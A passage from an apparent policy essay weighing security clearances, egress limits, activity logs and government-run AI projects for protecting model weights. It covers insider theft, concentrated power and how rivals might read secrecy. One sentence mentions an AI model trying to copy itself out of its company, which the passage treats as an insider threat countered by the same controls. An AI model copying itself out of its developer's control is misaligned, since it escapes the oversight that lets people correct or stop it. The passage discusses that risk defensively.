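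Classification would make more difference with someone like Snowden, who wanted to publish secrets rather than sell them. Trade secrets law mainly covers theft that benefits a foreign government or a business, so it might not cover an employee who posted a model's weights online on principle. Even with classification, the threat of prison deters only people who expect the government to catch them, and Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013.

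### What could a company do without clearances?

Many of the benefits that people associate with clearances don't require one:

| Benefit | Who can provide it |
|---|---|
| Classified warnings about threats | The government, and only to cleared people |
| Checks against intelligence files | The government, which could give the company just a recommendation |
| Polygraph tests | Mostly the government, because federal law stops most private employers from using them |
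| Questionnaires, interviews and regular rescreening | The company, within state law |
| Two-person approval, activity logs and limits on copying | The company |

For model weights, the controls in the last row probably matter most. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the system, a thief would need 200 days to remove them, with or without a clearance. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very effective and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would fail and seriously obstruct legitimate work.

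These controls also work when vetting cannot help, such as when a hacker takes over an honest employee's account or an AI model tries to copy itself out of the company. The draft SL5 standard treats such a model as a kind of insider and says that the defences against it largely overlap with those against foreign states.

A sensible order would be to install the technical controls first, then vet the small group who could bypass them, with the government's help where possible. The near-clearance checks that Just Security proposes would suit this group. Only employees who receive classified warnings or do classified work would then need actual clearances. This approach would protect research ideas less well, because a company can't limit how much an employee remembers.

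### Concentrated power

The larger proposals would also change who controls the technology. If the government directed the research and used the results, no independent supplier could do what Anthropic did and refuse a use it objected to. Employees would find it harder to protest, because they couldn't tell many of the colleagues whose support they needed what the protest was about.

Aschenbrenner replies that leaving superintelligence to a private company may be worse. If it is as powerful as he expects, the company would hold that power under an unelected chief executive, whereas a government at least has courts, a legislature and a military chain of command. This is a good argument against letting one company decide everything, but secrecy weakens the safeguards it relies on, because judges and most members of Congress can't check a programme they know little about.

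Recent policy gives critics more reason to worry. EPIC points out that the Biden administration's memorandum on national security AI came with a framework that prohibited some uses and required extra scrutiny for others. NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum without a similar framework. Small Wars Journal calls NSPM-11's language on civil liberties strong but notes that the new memorandum creates no dedicated body to enforce that language.

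Strict security doesn't require a single project, however. Several companies could meet the same standard, with cleared inspectors checking them, while keeping their own owners and competing with each other. Keeping the companies separate would leave more people in a position to object, but it would also give spies more places to attack.

### Would rivals see secrecy as a threat?

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme. Chinese researchers could draw a similar conclusion if America's best-known AI scientists stopped publishing and disappeared from conferences.

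China might respond by speeding up its own research, spying more or sabotaging the American project. The SL5 standard assumes that states will have strong reasons either to obtain AI that can improve itself or to keep rivals from getting it. If Chinese officials believed that the project would soon give the United States a decisive advantage, they might think it was more dangerous to wait than to act.

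One reply is that China and the United States are already competing and spying on each other, so secrecy would add little to the rivalry. This argument is more persuasive for the smaller proposals. Banks and chip makers guard their secrets without anyone seeing it as preparation for war, and an AI company could guard its weights the same way. Moving hundreds of researchers to a government site would be much harder to explain as ordinary security.

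The government could also announce the project and its purpose and keep only the methods secret. That might reassure a rival about a project to cure diseases, but the same model could probably also be used to attack computer networks. Inspectors couldn't easily confirm the model's purpose without learning how it worked.

Supporters can answer that secrecy is worth some alarm if it preserves a long lead, but the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared by British security, passed details of the bomb to Moscow while working on the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.
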